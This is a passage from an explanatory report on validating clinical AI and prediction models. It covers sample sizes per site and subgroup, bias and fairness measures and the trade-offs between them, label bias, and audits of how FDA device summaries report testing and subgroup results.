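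The literature gives much more guidance on how many patients a validation study needs than on how many sites. An old rule of thumb requires at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2024) replaces it with a sample size calculation for each model. For a COVID-19 model with an expected AUC of 0.77, in a population where 43% of patients deteriorate, the rule of thumb would require 233 patients. Estimating the AUC with a confidence interval 0.1 wide would take 347 patients, and checking calibration properly would take 949, 408 of whom deteriorate.

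The number of patients needed rises quickly as the outcome becomes rarer. *P-POSSUM Falls Short*, a 2025 study of complications after ovarian cancer surgery, calculated how many patients a future model would need for a precise comparison of predicted and actual cases. It would need about 400 if half of patients had the outcome, 1,538 if a fifth had it, and 18,839 if 2% had it. A developer who wants that precision at every site needs that many patients at each one. *A note on closed-form solutions for estimating sample size* (2026) gives direct formulas for the number of patients needed to estimate AUC precisely.

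Testing at many sites does not make up for having few cases at each. In *Clustered flexible calibration plots for binary outcomes using random effects modeling*, Barreñada, De Cock Campo and colleagues (2025) simulated tests at 5 or 30 hospitals, each with 20 or 200 patients who had the outcome. They compared several ways to draw prediction intervals around a calibration curve, and the intervals were generally too narrow. With only 20 such patients per hospital, most of the methods were less reliable with 30 hospitals than with 5. So a developer with a fixed budget cannot just spread its patients across as many hospitals as possible.

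Prediction intervals have another weakness when there are few sites. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* that the 95% is average coverage over many repetitions of the whole process, so any single interval may cover much more or much less than 95% of future sites.

This work has not produced an agreed minimum number of sites. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap* argues against a universal standard and proposes matching testing to where the model will be used and how much harm an error could do. A tool for one hospital could be tested on that hospital's later patients, while a product for national sale needs testing at many hospitals.

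### Do a few external sites prove anything?

Van Calster and colleagues argue that no one should call a model "validated", because patients and measurements differ between places and change over time. They cite a model for predicting deaths from COVID-19 that researchers tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. The average AUC was 0.77, with a prediction interval of 0.63 to 0.87. The ratio of actual to predicted deaths averaged 0.65, with a prediction interval of 0.23 to 1.89, so at a new hospital the model could predict about four times as many deaths as occur, or only about half as many. A single external study shows only how a model performed in one setting at one time, and they write that even good results from dozens of sites would not guarantee good results at the next.

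In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* (2023), Youssef, Pencina and colleagues argue that each hospital should test a model on its own patients before using it, often in silent mode, and repeat the test regularly. They say that developers choose external datasets for their availability, and that many models use inputs that reflect how a hospital works as well as how sick the patient is. They would be suspicious if a readmission model worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai. They also note that, after criticism of the Epic Sepsis Model's performance, the company behind it said it would tune the model to each hospital.

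Collins and colleagues reply that good results at more sites make success elsewhere more likely but do not guarantee it. *From bedside to bench* (2026) calls external validation essential for any tool meant for use beyond the place that developed it, and recommends that researchers repeat it as care changes. Van Calster and colleagues recommend both broad external testing and a local study before use.

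The disagreement is mainly about the purpose of the evidence. A regulator has to decide before any customer has tested the device locally, and for that decision, results from a few external sites are more useful for revealing problems than for ruling them out. If a device's AUC falls from 0.95 to 0.70 at two of three new hospitals, the regulator has good reason to keep it off the market. A fourth hospital would still have reason to test a device that did well at all three.

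Local testing is limited by the number of patients at each site. *Causally Constrained and Uncertainty-Aware Cardiopulmonary Risk Prediction* (2026) used data from 33 hospitals in a lung screening trial. Only 12 had enough patients to build even the simplest model reliably on their own data, and none had enough for any of the eight standard models in the comparison. Youssef and colleagues believe that small amounts of local data can still help tune an existing model. They may be right, since tuning takes less data than building a model, but measuring the tuned model's performance is harder. If a hospital measured an AUC of 0.90 on 20 diseased and 200 healthy patients, the confidence interval would be roughly 0.81 to 0.99.

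## How subgroup performance and bias are measured

A test at 40 hospitals can still include only 20 cancers in women under 40, which limits how much anyone can learn about the device's performance in that group.

### Choosing the subgroups

Most subgroup analyses start with sex, age and race. Clinical characteristics, such as disease stage or other illnesses, and technical ones, such as the scanner or the angle of the image, can matter more. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, trained a model to recognize an enlarged heart, using a collection of 223,228 chest X-rays with more than 80 recorded characteristics. Sensitivity was 48% in men and 46% in women, but it was 59% when the X-ray beam passed from back to front, the preferred view, and 46% when it passed from front to back, which magnifies the heart.

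The team then looked for subgroups without using the recorded characteristics, clustering the test images by the model's predictions and by numerical features that a second, general-purpose model extracted from each image. Sensitivity ranged from 10% to 98% across the resulting 15 groups, compared with 39% to 60% across the recorded subgroups. The groups were most strongly linked to how staff had taken the image. Some gaps had no recorded explanation. For example, two groups whose main known feature was support devices, such as tubes, differed by 24 percentage points in sensitivity.

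The wide range is partly a product of the method. Because the clustering used the model's predictions, some groups consist largely of images that the model flags. If the model flags nearly everyone in a group, it will catch nearly all the disease there but clear almost nobody. The group with 98% sensitivity had a specificity of 2%. A hospital also cannot use such groups to warn patients in advance, because membership depends partly on the model's output. The method is more useful for showing developers where to look for problems. One of the weaker groups, for example, had an unusual number of patients with pacemakers.

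A model can also work well for women and for Black patients but poorly for Black women, so developers need to check combinations of characteristics. Two sexes, four age bands, five racial groups and three scanner makers give 120 groups, and a test with 1,200 diseased patients would average only ten in each. *meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025) describes a free software toolbox that lets the analyst set a minimum group size and limit how many characteristics to combine. The toolbox compares each group with patients who differ on every defining characteristic, for example women under 25 with men aged 25 and over. This keeps the number of tests manageable, but it leaves out men under 25 and women aged 25 and over, so the result cannot show whether a gap comes from sex, age or the combination.

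### How many patients a subgroup needs

If a device finds 18 of 20 cancers in a subgroup, its sensitivity there is 90%. The simplest formula for a 95% confidence interval gives 77% to 103%, which is impossible. Wilson's formula avoids this problem. For a proportion p measured in n patients, with z = 1.96, the interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

If a device detects 18 of 20 cancers in a subgroup, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 70% to 97%. The device could be missing almost one cancer in three or only one in thirty.

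| Diseased patients in the subgroup | Found by the device | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 70% to 97% |
| 50 | 45 | 79% to 96% |
| 140 | 126 | 84% to 94% |
| 500 | 450 | 87% to 92% |

To plan a study, statisticians often use a shorter formula, n = z²p(1 − p)/d², where d is the margin of error. A margin of 5 points around a sensitivity of 90% requires 3.84 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.0025, or about 139 diseased patients in each subgroup. In its draft, FDA asks for numbers like this only when the manufacturer makes a specific claim about the subgroup.

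Only patients with the condition being detected count toward the 139. In the study by Bissoto and colleagues, 1,696 test images showed a collapsed lung. The margin of error in that group was 1 point for accuracy but 25 points for sensitivity, because few of those images also showed an enlarged heart.

The requirement is especially hard to meet in screening. If 1% of people have the disease and the subgroup makes up 5% of the population, the developer would have to screen about 278,000 people to find 139 cases in the subgroup. Developers therefore often add cases from archives. Estimates of sensitivity and specificity can still be sound if the archived cases are typical, but the share of flagged patients who have the disease will be far too high unless the analyst recalculates it for the real prevalence.

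Models also predict less accurately for groups with few patients in the development data. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* shows how to estimate the error for each group before collecting data. In its breast cancer example of 920 patients, the expected average error in predicted risk was 3.2 points for premenopausal women, who made up 26% of the dataset, and 2.7 points for postmenopausal women.

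### Why "no significant difference" does not mean equal

Showing that a device performs differently in two groups takes many more patients than measuring its performance in one. If a device's true sensitivity is 90% in one group and 85% in another, a study needs about 685 patients with the disease in each group, by a standard calculation, to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap.

*KAISEN* (2026), a method for auditing clinical risk models, estimates that detecting a 5-point gap in error rates with 80% power takes roughly 8,000 patients per group, probably including healthy patients. This estimate may be low, since its simulations gave 73% power with 8,000 patients and 88% with 12,000. Few datasets come close to 8,000 patients per group, and none of the 78 subgroups in its benchmark reached that size. The median subgroup had 308 patients, and the smallest, Black patients without insurance,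 had 30.

An underpowered test usually finds no significant difference between groups, which is easily mistaken for evidence that a device works equally well in both. Suppose a device finds 900 of 1,000 cancers in group A and 16 of 20 in group B. The gap is 10 points, and a standard test gives a non-significant p-value of about 0.14. But the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 2 points in group B's favor to 32 points in group A's, so the data are consistent with either equal performance or dangerously bad performance in group B.

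Some groups are so small that no result could be statistically significant. If half of all patients get a negative prediction, all five members of a five-person group will get the same prediction by chance 1 time in 16, which is above the usual 5% limit. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calls this size range the "no-power" zone. At the same rate, at least nine people in a group of ten must get a negative prediction before the test detects a disparity.

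The choice of test also affects whether a gap between subgroups is detected. In simulations with 500 patients, *FairTree* (2026) found that one method kept high power when the smaller group made up only 20% of the sample, while a permutation test, which shuffles the group labels to see how large a gap arises by chance, had low power throughout. Another tool, at its default setting, detected no effect in any of 24 conditions. A developer could therefore report finding no bias because of the software it chose.

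*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends treating such subgroups as unresolved. Its method detected the same planted gap in about 9% of runs when the subgroup had 5 members and in about 95% when it had 120. The paper advises analysts to report each subgroup's size, the raw gap, the confidence interval and the smallest gap the test could reliably detect. For groups too small for any test, it suggests examining how the model reaches its decisions, which features it relies on and how staff use it.

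A developer who wants to show that performance is equal across groups needs an equivalence test. The developer first states the largest acceptable gap, then checks whether the whole confidence interval for the gap lies within that limit. With a limit of 5 points and a true sensitivity of 90% in both groups, the test needs about 760 diseased patients per group to have an 80% chance of success.

Testing many subgroups creates the opposite risk, false alarms. If a device works equally well in all of 20 independent subgroups and the analyst tests each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides 5% by the number of tests. The Holm–Bonferroni method, which Sutariya and Petersen use, is less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 5% divided by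 one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. With p-values of 0.001, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04, two results are significant under Bonferroni and all four under Holm–Bonferroni. Either correction makes real gaps harder to detect. FDA asks manufacturers to describe in advance how they will handle multiple comparisons.

### The main measures of bias

Each measure below compares a group A with a group B. "Sens" is sensitivity, and PPV is positive predictive value.

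| Measure | What the analyst calculates | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Sens(A) − Sens(B) | False alarms |
| Equalized odds | The gaps in sensitivity and in specificity; often the larger of the two | How often a flag is correct |
| AUC difference | AUC(A) − AUC(B) | The effect of using one threshold for both groups |
| Calibration difference | Among patients with the same score, the share with the disease in A minus the share in B | How well the score separates sick from healthy |
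| Predictive parity | PPV(A) − PPV(B) | Missed cases |
| Worst-group performance | The lowest result in any group | How the other groups fare |

Research papers commonly write the equal opportunity difference as P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, B), where Y = 1 means the patient has the disease and Ŷ = 1 means the model flags the patient. In the first section's example, sensitivity is 92% in group A and 70% in group B, so the difference is 22 percentage points. If specificity was 90% in group A and 96% in group B, the equalized odds difference is 22 points when defined as the larger of the sensitivity and specificity gaps, but 14 when defined as their average. Researchers use both definitions, so readers need the formula to interpret a reported figure.

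Others report ratios. *A Flexible-Horizon Clinical Decision Support Model for Dementia Early Detection* divides each group's sensitivity by that of a reference group, such as White patients. The choice of measure can change how serious a gap looks. Sensitivities of 85% and 90% seem close to equal, with a ratio of 0.94, but the first group has a 50% higher rate of missed cases (15% against 10%).

Overall accuracy is a poor basis for comparing groups because it depends on prevalence. A model with a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 95% is 93% accurate where 5% of patients have the disease and 77% accurate where 40% do. In a skin lesion test by Sutariya and Petersen, accuracy differed significantly between subgroups but AUC did not, apparently because prevalence differed. They also advise against comparing precision-recall curves, which plot positive predictive value against sensitivity,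 because these depend on prevalence too. *One Size Fits None* (2025) used the area under that curve to compare subgroups in a test of mortality prediction, so some of the gaps it measured could come from different death rates.

The AUC does not depend on prevalence, but it can hide a gap that affects patients. In a chest X-ray test, Sutariya and Petersen found that a model wrongly labeled sick patients as having "no finding" significantly more often in some racial groups than in others, although AUC did not differ significantly. The groups' ROC curves were similar, but the shared threshold fell at a different point on each. However, the test set had only about 35 patients with no finding in each racial group, too few to rule out a moderate difference in AUC.

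Calibration is difficult to compare between groups of different sizes. The usual summary, expected calibration error, sorts patients into bins by predicted risk and averages the gap between predicted and observed risk. If a perfectly calibrated model gives every patient in a bin a 20% risk, chance alone produces an average gap of about 10 points when the bin has 10 patients and about 1 point when it has 1,000. The model will therefore appear worse calibrated for the smaller group even though it is equally good for both. Corrected versions of the measure exist, and the toolbox includes one.

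Worst-group performance has a similar weakness. If a device has a true sensitivity of 90% in each of ten subgroups, and each subgroup includes 20 diseased patients, at least one subgroup will show a sensitivity of 80% or lower in about three evaluations out of four. The worst result needs its own confidence interval, which should account for the analyst having picked the lowest of ten.

### Why a model cannot satisfy every measure

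Suppose a device has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity in two groups, but 10% of group A and 2% of group B have the disease. The results for 1,000 patients in each group are as follows.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased patients | 100 | 20 |
| Diseased patients flagged | 90 | 18 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 90 | 98 |
| Positive predictive value | 50% | 16% |

The device satisfies equal opportunity and equalized odds exactly, but a flag is correct half the time in group A and about one time in six in group B. Flagged patients in group B are therefore much more likely to have unnecessary follow-up tests.

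The developer could equalize predictive value by raising the threshold in group B until half its flags are correct. If the scores of sick and healthy patients follow bell curves of equal width, sensitivity in group B would fall to about 63%, and the model would miss about 37% of the group's disease cases instead of 10%.

Better engineering cannot remove the conflict unless the device becomes perfect. The quantities are tied together by arithmetic:

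false-alarm rate = prevalence / (1 − prevalence) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × sensitivity

If two groups have the same sensitivity and the same PPV but different prevalence, their false-alarm rates must differ.

Calibration can conflict with equal error rates even where prevalence is the same. For example, a model might give half the patients in group A a 5% risk and the other half a 95% risk, while giving half of group B a 40% risk and the other half a 60% risk. Both groups have a prevalence of 50%, and every predicted risk is correct. With a threshold of 50%, sensitivity is 95% in group A and 60% in group B. The model uses its inputs as well as possible, but they provide less information about group B.

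Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show mathematically that a model that predicts as well as possible for every group will be calibrated in each, but generally won't have equal sensitivity and specificity across groups. The main exception is when groups differ only in how common the disease is and the model doesn't use group membership, as in the 10% and 2% example. They conclude that equal performance is an unreliable sign of fairness, even with representative data.

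One suggested way to find the cause of a gap is a weighted comparison. Suppose a device's sensitivity is 95% on standard X-rays and 75% on portable ones, whoever the patient is. If 20% of group A's images and 80% of group B's are portable, sensitivity is 91% in group A and 79% in group B. Reweighting group A's images to match group B's mix lowers group A's sensitivity to 79%, and the gap disappears. The portable images caused the gap, so the developer should improve the device's performance on them.

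The method can also mislead if the analyst controls for all of the model's inputs. Pfohl and colleagues warn that a model that fits one group badly can then pass the test, because the weighting attributes its errors to the type of patient. They tested the approach on simulated data and on American census data about income and health insurance, so it still needs testing on medical devices. Weighting also does not make a gap harmless, because the device still finds only 79% of the disease in group B.

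### Who decides how large a gap is acceptable

In its draft, FDA lists many suitable measures of diagnostic performance, including sensitivity, specificity, predictive values and calibration plots, but it recommends no measure of bias and no maximum acceptable gap between groups. It wants evidence on whether a device benefits demographic groups "similarly" but doesn't define the word. It defines AI bias as a tendency to produce systematically incorrect results because of limited training data or mistaken assumptions. A device that made the same systematic error in everyone could therefore be biased without any gap between groups.

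The EU's AI Act and the TRIPOD+AI checklist also leave the choice of measure to the developer.

FDA has been more specific about pulse oximeters. In a separate draft, also from January 2025, it recommends success criteria for "non-disparate performance" across skin pigmentation levels. A manufacturer that meets them can say so on the package, and FDA intends to keep a public list of these products. The draft is not binding, but it shows that the agency can set a standard for equal performance when a device measures one well-defined quantity and the source of the problem is known. Setting one for AI-enabled devices as a class would be harder, since they detect many different diseases and the harm from a missed case varies.

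Research teams choose their own measures of bias. *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* uses equal opportunity to assess a calculator for urinary infections in children, because a child with an infection should have the same chance of a high-risk result whatever their race. *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, a lung cancer study, uses statistical significance to test for equalized odds. In *An AI-Assisted Tool to Predict Continuous Glucose Monitor Adherence in Children*, a study protocol from Oman, the team will adjust the threshold for each group if the share of missed cases differs by more than 10 percentage points between sexes, age bands or regions.

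The team chose the Omani rule before seeing any results, which is an advantage. But a fixed limit on the observed gap doesn't account for chance. If two groups each had 50 children with the outcome and the model's true miss rate was 20% in both, the observed gap in miss rates would exceed 10 percentage points about one time in six.

*The ethics of data mining in healthcare* describes choosing a measure as a policy decision, because the trade-offs in critical-care triage differ from those in screening. In practice, the manufacturer makes that decision, and one that computes several measures after the test can publish the one with the smallest gap between subgroups.

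### Race as a category

Critics argue that racial categories are social labels that vary between countries and group together very different people. "Asian", for example, covers patients of Indian, Chinese and Filipino descent. If a gap is caused by skin tone, scanner type or late diagnosis, developers should measure that factor directly. FDA takes this approach to pigmentation in its draft guidance on pulse oximeters. Bissoto and colleagues similarly argue that gaps between the sexes in chest X-ray models often come from factors related to sex, such as support devices.

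Supporters of reporting by race reply that nobody knows the cause of a performance gap in advance. Race is often the only recorded clue that a group has had worse access to care or older equipment. A gap by race gives developers a reason to look for the cause, and they would lose that warning if they dropped the category first. The two positions are compatible if developers report results by race and then test the suspected causes, for example with a weighted comparison.

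Whether a model should use race as an input is a separate question. The first version of the urinary infection calculator treated Black children as lower risk, which could lead to fewer tests for them. Its developers later replaced race with the child's history of infection and the length of the fever. Pfohl and colleagues show that including group membership improves predictions when it carries information that the other inputs lack. The opposing argument is that this information may reflect past inequality, such as infections that doctors never looked for, and that the model would then preserve that inequality. Leaving race out does not guarantee equal results, because a model can infer race from an X-ray. Developers also still need data on race to check for a gap between groups.

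### Missing and inferred demographics

When a dataset does not record race, the FDA asks the manufacturer to justify the lack of subgroup results. Some analysts would instead infer race from surnames and addresses, or have a model predict it from the image. Either method lets them analyze old archives and avoids asking patients for sensitive information.

But small errors in the inference can make a large gap look much smaller. Suppose a test includes 10,000 diseased patients, 500 of them in group B, and the device's sensitivity is 90% in group A and 70% in group B. If the method misclassifies 5% of each group, the patients it labels as group B will include 475 from group B and 475 from group A. Their measured sensitivity will be 80%, so the gap will look about half its true size.

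An analyst who knows how often race inferred from names is wrong can correct for the errors, but only if a sample of patients has reported their own race and the errors are unrelated to the device's performance. Patients whose names don't fit the expected pattern may also differ in income, language or access to care. Recorded race data can also be unevenly incomplete if patients who fear discrimination are less willing to answer. Reporting results for the "unknown" group separately at least shows whether the device performs differently for those patients.

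Algorithms that search for subgroups where a model performs poorly are useful when demographic records are missing, mainly because they don't need them. They can show that a problem exists, but not whether it mostly affects one racial group.

### When the reference standard differs between groups

Every measure that uses a patient's true condition depends on the reference standard being equally good in every group. Suppose 100 patients in each of two groups have a disease, and the radiologists who label the images find all 100 in group A but only 80 in group B. A model that learned from similar labels finds 90 of the 100 recorded cases in group A and 72 of the 80 in group B, and it also misses the 20 patients the radiologists missed. Its measured sensitivity is 90% in both groups, but its true sensitivity in group B is 72%.

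The best-known real case involved a program that American health systems used to select patients for extra care. It used predicted future costs as a stand-in for need. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score, because the health system spent less on Black patients than on White patients with the same needs. The program predicted costs well for both groups. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

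Pfohl and colleagues point out that analysts cannot detect this kind of error from the data alone and need outside knowledge of how the labels went wrong. FDA asks manufacturers that rely on clinicians' labels to report how much the clinicians' labels vary. It doesn't specifically ask for this by subgroup, though a difference between subgroups would be a useful warning.

A stronger reference standard, such as a biopsy or a year of follow-up, can correct errors in the radiologists' labels, but only some patients have a biopsy, and doctors choose which ones. If they order biopsies in group B only when the signs are obvious, the test set for group B will consist of easy cases, and the device's sensitivity there will look too high. A developer can reduce both the labeling errors and this selection bias by having a panel of experts relabel a random sample from each group, though the panel may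 make the same mistakes as the original radiologists.

### Corrections that make one group worse off

A developer who finds a gap can collect more data from the weaker group, retrain the model with a penalty for unequal errors, or set a different threshold for each group. Some of these methods can close the gap by making the model worse for the group it serves best.

In the first section's example, raising group A's threshold until its sensitivity fell to group B's 70% would bring the equal opportunity difference to zero. The device would then find 630 of the 900 cases in group A, 198 fewer than before, and nobody in group B would be better off.

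Lowering the threshold in group B is the more defensible correction, but it causes more false alarms. If specificity there is 90% and the scores follow bell curves of equal width, raising sensitivity to 92% would cut specificity to about 66%. Whether patients in group B benefit overall depends on the disease. Extra false alarms may be acceptable if the next step is a second look at the image, but much less so if it is surgery.

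The case for accepting a loss in one group is strongest when resources are scarce. If a hospital has 50 places in a follow-up program, making the model fairer means moving some places from one group to another. The case is weaker for a device that flags tumors, because finding one patient's cancer does not usually prevent the hospital from treating another's. *What makes clinical machine learning fair?* argues that any difference in performance deserves ethical scrutiny, even one that favors a disadvantaged group, but that some differences matter more morally than others.

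Lowering the stronger group's performance to close a gap does not improve worst-group performance. If group A's sensitivity falls from 92% to 70% to match the weaker group's, the worst result is still 70%. When developers report both worst-group performance and the gap, readers can easily see whether a smaller gap came from helping the weaker group.

Thresholds that depend on race also make race an input to the decision, so an American hospital using such a tool would come under the Section 1557 rule on discrimination, even if the developer introduced the thresholds to reduce a disparity. Adjusting by site or scanner avoids that problem. In the lung cancer study, the researchers recalibrated a model for each hospital by changing only its intercept, the constant that moves all predicted risks up or down together. This keeps the order of patients within each hospital the same, so the hospital's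 AUC does not change. It also does not make any other hospital's predictions worse.

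## What public summaries of FDA-authorized devices disclose

The FDA publishes a list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorized, and most entries lead to a public summary of the evidence. About 97% of the devices came through the 510(k) route, where the manufacturer writes the summary. Since 2021, several research teams have recorded which summaries give the number of test sites, the makeup of the test population or results by subgroup. Every team found large gaps, but their percentages differ widely, even for the same devices.

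### Devices authorized up to 2023

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Stronger FDA Approval Standards for AI Medical Devices*, describe their 2021 audit of the 130 AI-enabled devices that FDA authorized from January 2015 to December 2020. From each device's public summary, they recorded the number of patients and sites, the performance figures, and whether the company tested the device on stored data or on new patients. They found only tests on stored data for 126 devices.

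Of the 130 summaries, 41 gave the number of test sites. Four devices were tested at one site, eight at two, and 29 (22% of the 130) at three or more. FDA now gives three sites as an example, though some of the sites counted here may also have supplied development data. The audit's most quoted figure, that 93 devices (72%) had no publicly reported multi-site test, combines the four single-site devices with 89 whose summaries gave no number.

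Seventeen summaries (13%) included performance by demographic subgroup. Fifty-nine omitted the sample size, and the median among the rest was 300. If half the patients in a 300-patient test had the disease, a subgroup making up a tenth of the sample would include about 15 patients with the disease, too few to estimate sensitivity precisely.

To show why the number of sites matters, the team trained three research models to detect a collapsed lung on chest X-rays, each on data from a different institution, and tested them all on patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The AUC gap between White and Black patients was 0.024 for the model trained at that hospital, and 0.043 and 0.109 for the two trained elsewhere. A company that tests its device only where it developed it could therefore report a racial gap several times smaller than the gap at another hospital.

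*Health Disparities and Reporting Gaps in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Enabled Medical Devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, 2024) covers the public summaries of 692 devices from 1995 to 2023. A reviewer with expertise in computer science, medicine or clinical research read each summary and recorded items based on CONSORT-AI, and the team settled unclear cases by consensus. Only 25 summaries (3.6%) gave race or ethnicity, and six gave any socioeconomic information. The paper reports that 134 summaries (19.4%) gave age and 81.6% did not, but these percentages add up to 101%. The sample size was missing from 62.8% of summaries, and 13 (1.9%) linked to a scientific paper.

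A 2025 audit of benefit and risk reporting examined almost the same list, 691 devices cleared by July 2023. Six researchers using a shared codebook found the number of sites in 127 summaries (18.4%), with a median of four sites and an interquartile range of two to seven. Sixty summaries (8.7%) reported performance for at least one subgroup: 49 by sex, 37 by age and 17 by race or ethnicity. Some covered more than one.

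### Devices authorized since then

Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, examined all 903 devices on FDA's list at the end of August 2024. Manufacturers reported a clinical performance study for 505 devices, stated that they had done none for 218, and did not say whether they had done one for 180. Of the 505 studies, 145 (28.7%) included information on sex subgroups and 117 (23.2%) on age subgroups. The summaries gave sensitivity for 183 devices and did not specify the study design for 259 of the 505. The team also recorded numbers of sites, but the article's main results do not give a total.

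*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) covers all 168 devices authorized in 2024, with data extracted by hand. Seventy-three summaries (43.5%) gave the sex of the patients, and 26 (15.5%) gave race or ethnicity. Muralidharan and colleagues had found 25 summaries that gave race or ethnicity for the whole period from 1995 to 2023. Almarie and colleagues did not measure how many summaries gave performance by sex or race.

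Two other teams looked mainly at how manufacturers describe the model. One scored 1,012 summaries up to December 2024 on 17 characteristics of the model and its performance, and the average summary covered 3.3 of them. Loganathan, Friedman and colleagues (2026), in *Current state of Food and Drug Administration-approved artificial intelligence/machine learning medical devices*, found that 55.8% of 1,016 devices had a description more specific than "artificial intelligence", such as deep learning. Fewer than a fifth of the summaries mentioned any prospective validation.

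*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, August 2026) is the largest count so far and covers devices authorized up to December 5, 2025. The team looked for clinical trials instead of coding the text of each summary. Software collected trial registration numbers from FDA's 510(k) pages, and reviewers read the registry entries. The team also ran an automated search of PubMed, a database of medical papers, for product names together with outcomes such as death or readmission.

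They linked 34 devices (2.5%) to a registered trial. Twelve had results posted on the registry, 12 had a peer-reviewed paper, and three had a trial whose main outcome was one patients would notice, such as survival or serious illness. The team classed four of the 34 as retrospective, although the whole group is usually described as prospective trials. Nine of the 34 included a subgroup analysis: five by sex, four by age and three by race or ethnicity, with some overlap. Nine enrolled fewer than 100 people.

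Radiology had three trials for 1,059 devices, so percentages of radiology trials can mislead. A coauthor told AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* that a third of radiology trials excluded pregnant women, which means one trial did.

*Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* (Salih, Díaz and colleagues, 2026) is the only audit here that gives yearly figures into 2025. The researchers downloaded 1,105 summaries from 2021 to 2025 and searched them automatically for words such as "bias", "robustness" and "reproducibility". Seven people then judged whether each mention came with real evidence on six principles from the FUTURE-AI guideline. The researchers dropped 586 summaries that had no relevant evidence. Of the remaining 519, 25.0% had evidence on fairness, such as subgroup analysis, and 33.5% had evidence on "universality", such as tests at several institutions.

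### Why the percentages differ

The table shows each result as a share of all the devices the team started with, so some figures are lower than the published ones. "No figure" means the published results include no total for that item.

| Audit | Devices | Test sites | Makeup of the patients | Results by subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 130, from 2015 to 2020 | Number given for 41 (31.5%); more than one site for 37 (28.5%) | No figure | 17 (13.1%) |
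| Muralidharan and colleagues | 692, from 1995 to 2023 | No figure | Race or ethnicity 25 (3.6%); age 134 (19.4%) | No figure |
| 2025 benefit and risk audit | 691, from 1995 to July 2023 | Number given for 127 (18.4%) | 31 (4.5%) | 60 (8.7%) |
| Windecker and colleagues | 903, up to August 2024 | No figure | Sex 145 (16.1%); age 117 (13.0%) | Not separated from makeup |
| Almarie and colleagues | 168, from 2024 | No figure | Sex 73 (43.5%); race or ethnicity 26 (15.5%) | No figure |
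| Salih and colleagues | 1,105, from 2021 to 2025 | Several sites, cohorts or scanners, or external data: 174 (15.7%) | No figure | 130 (11.8%), including other bias checks |
| Abulibdeh and colleagues | 1,357, up to December 2025 | No figure | No figure | 9 registered trials (0.7%) |

The choice of denominator can roughly double a percentage. Windecker and colleagues' figure for sex is 28.7% of devices with a reported study but 16.1% of all devices. A similar recalculation lowers Salih and colleagues' fairness figure from 25.0% to 11.8%. Counting every device can be unfair to manufacturers, however, because FDA's list includes scanners and programs that sharpen images or outline organs, and a program that only sharpens images has no sensitivity to report.

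The teams also counted different things as reporting. Muralidharan and colleagues found patient demographics in 22.1% of summaries, while the audit of nearly the same 691 devices found them in 4.5%. The second team sorted the 31 summaries it counted by the share of participants from racial or ethnic minorities, so its figure is more comparable to the first team's 3.6% for race and ethnicity. The first team found no sample size in 435 summaries, and the second found none in 368. The documents were practically the same, so most of this gap of nearly ten percentage points must come from how the teams coded them. Small differences between audits are therefore weak evidence that reporting has changed.

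Some categories are broader than their names suggest. Windecker and colleagues recorded whether companies gave baseline information for sex and age subgroups, so a summary that only stated how many women took part could count. Muralidharan and colleagues counted race or ethnicity as reported if the summary gave it for either the tested or the intended patients. Salih and colleagues accepted a test on several scanners as evidence of universality, even if it took place at one hospital. Their fairness category included steps to reduce bias, and their coding guide lists randomizing the order of cases as an example. None of these categories records the results a hospital would most like to know, such as the device's sensitivity in women at a site that supplied no development data.

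Keyword searches can also understate how much developers report. Salih and colleagues' search terms did not include "subgroup", "race" or "site". A summary that gave sensitivity by race at five hospitals might contain none of their terms, although the team says it also manually checked summaries that had no match.

The audits differ most in the share of devices they link to published papers. Muralidharan and colleagues counted only links inside the summaries and found them for 1.9% of devices. In the audit of 691 devices, a search of two databases found at least one related peer-reviewed paper for 39.4%. Abulibdeh and colleagues counted only papers from registered trials and found them for 0.9%. Their trial count depends on manufacturers putting registration numbers in FDA documents, so it would miss a trial that a hospital ran independently after the product went on sale. Their count of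 34 trials is therefore a minimum, and the "3 actually tested" in the paper's title is more definite than the method allows.

### Whether disclosure has improved

Public summaries probably report patients' race and ethnicity more often than they used to. Two teams that reviewed the 1995–2023 summaries found that 3.6% and 4.5% reported them, compared with 15.5% in 2024. The earlier figures are averages over 28 years, so the comparison cannot show when the increase happened. A summary can also report that, for example, 12% of patients were Black without giving any results for them.

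The share of summaries with subgroup results was 13.1% in the 2015–2020 audit, 8.7% in the audit of 691 devices and 11.8% in the 2021–2025 audit, which used the broadest definition. The three audits show no clear trend. Within the 2021–2025 audit, however, the share meeting its fairness definition rose from 12.8% in 2021 to 33.5% in 2025 among the summaries kept after screening. If the team kept the same proportion each year, about 47%, the share of all summaries rose from about 6% to 16%.

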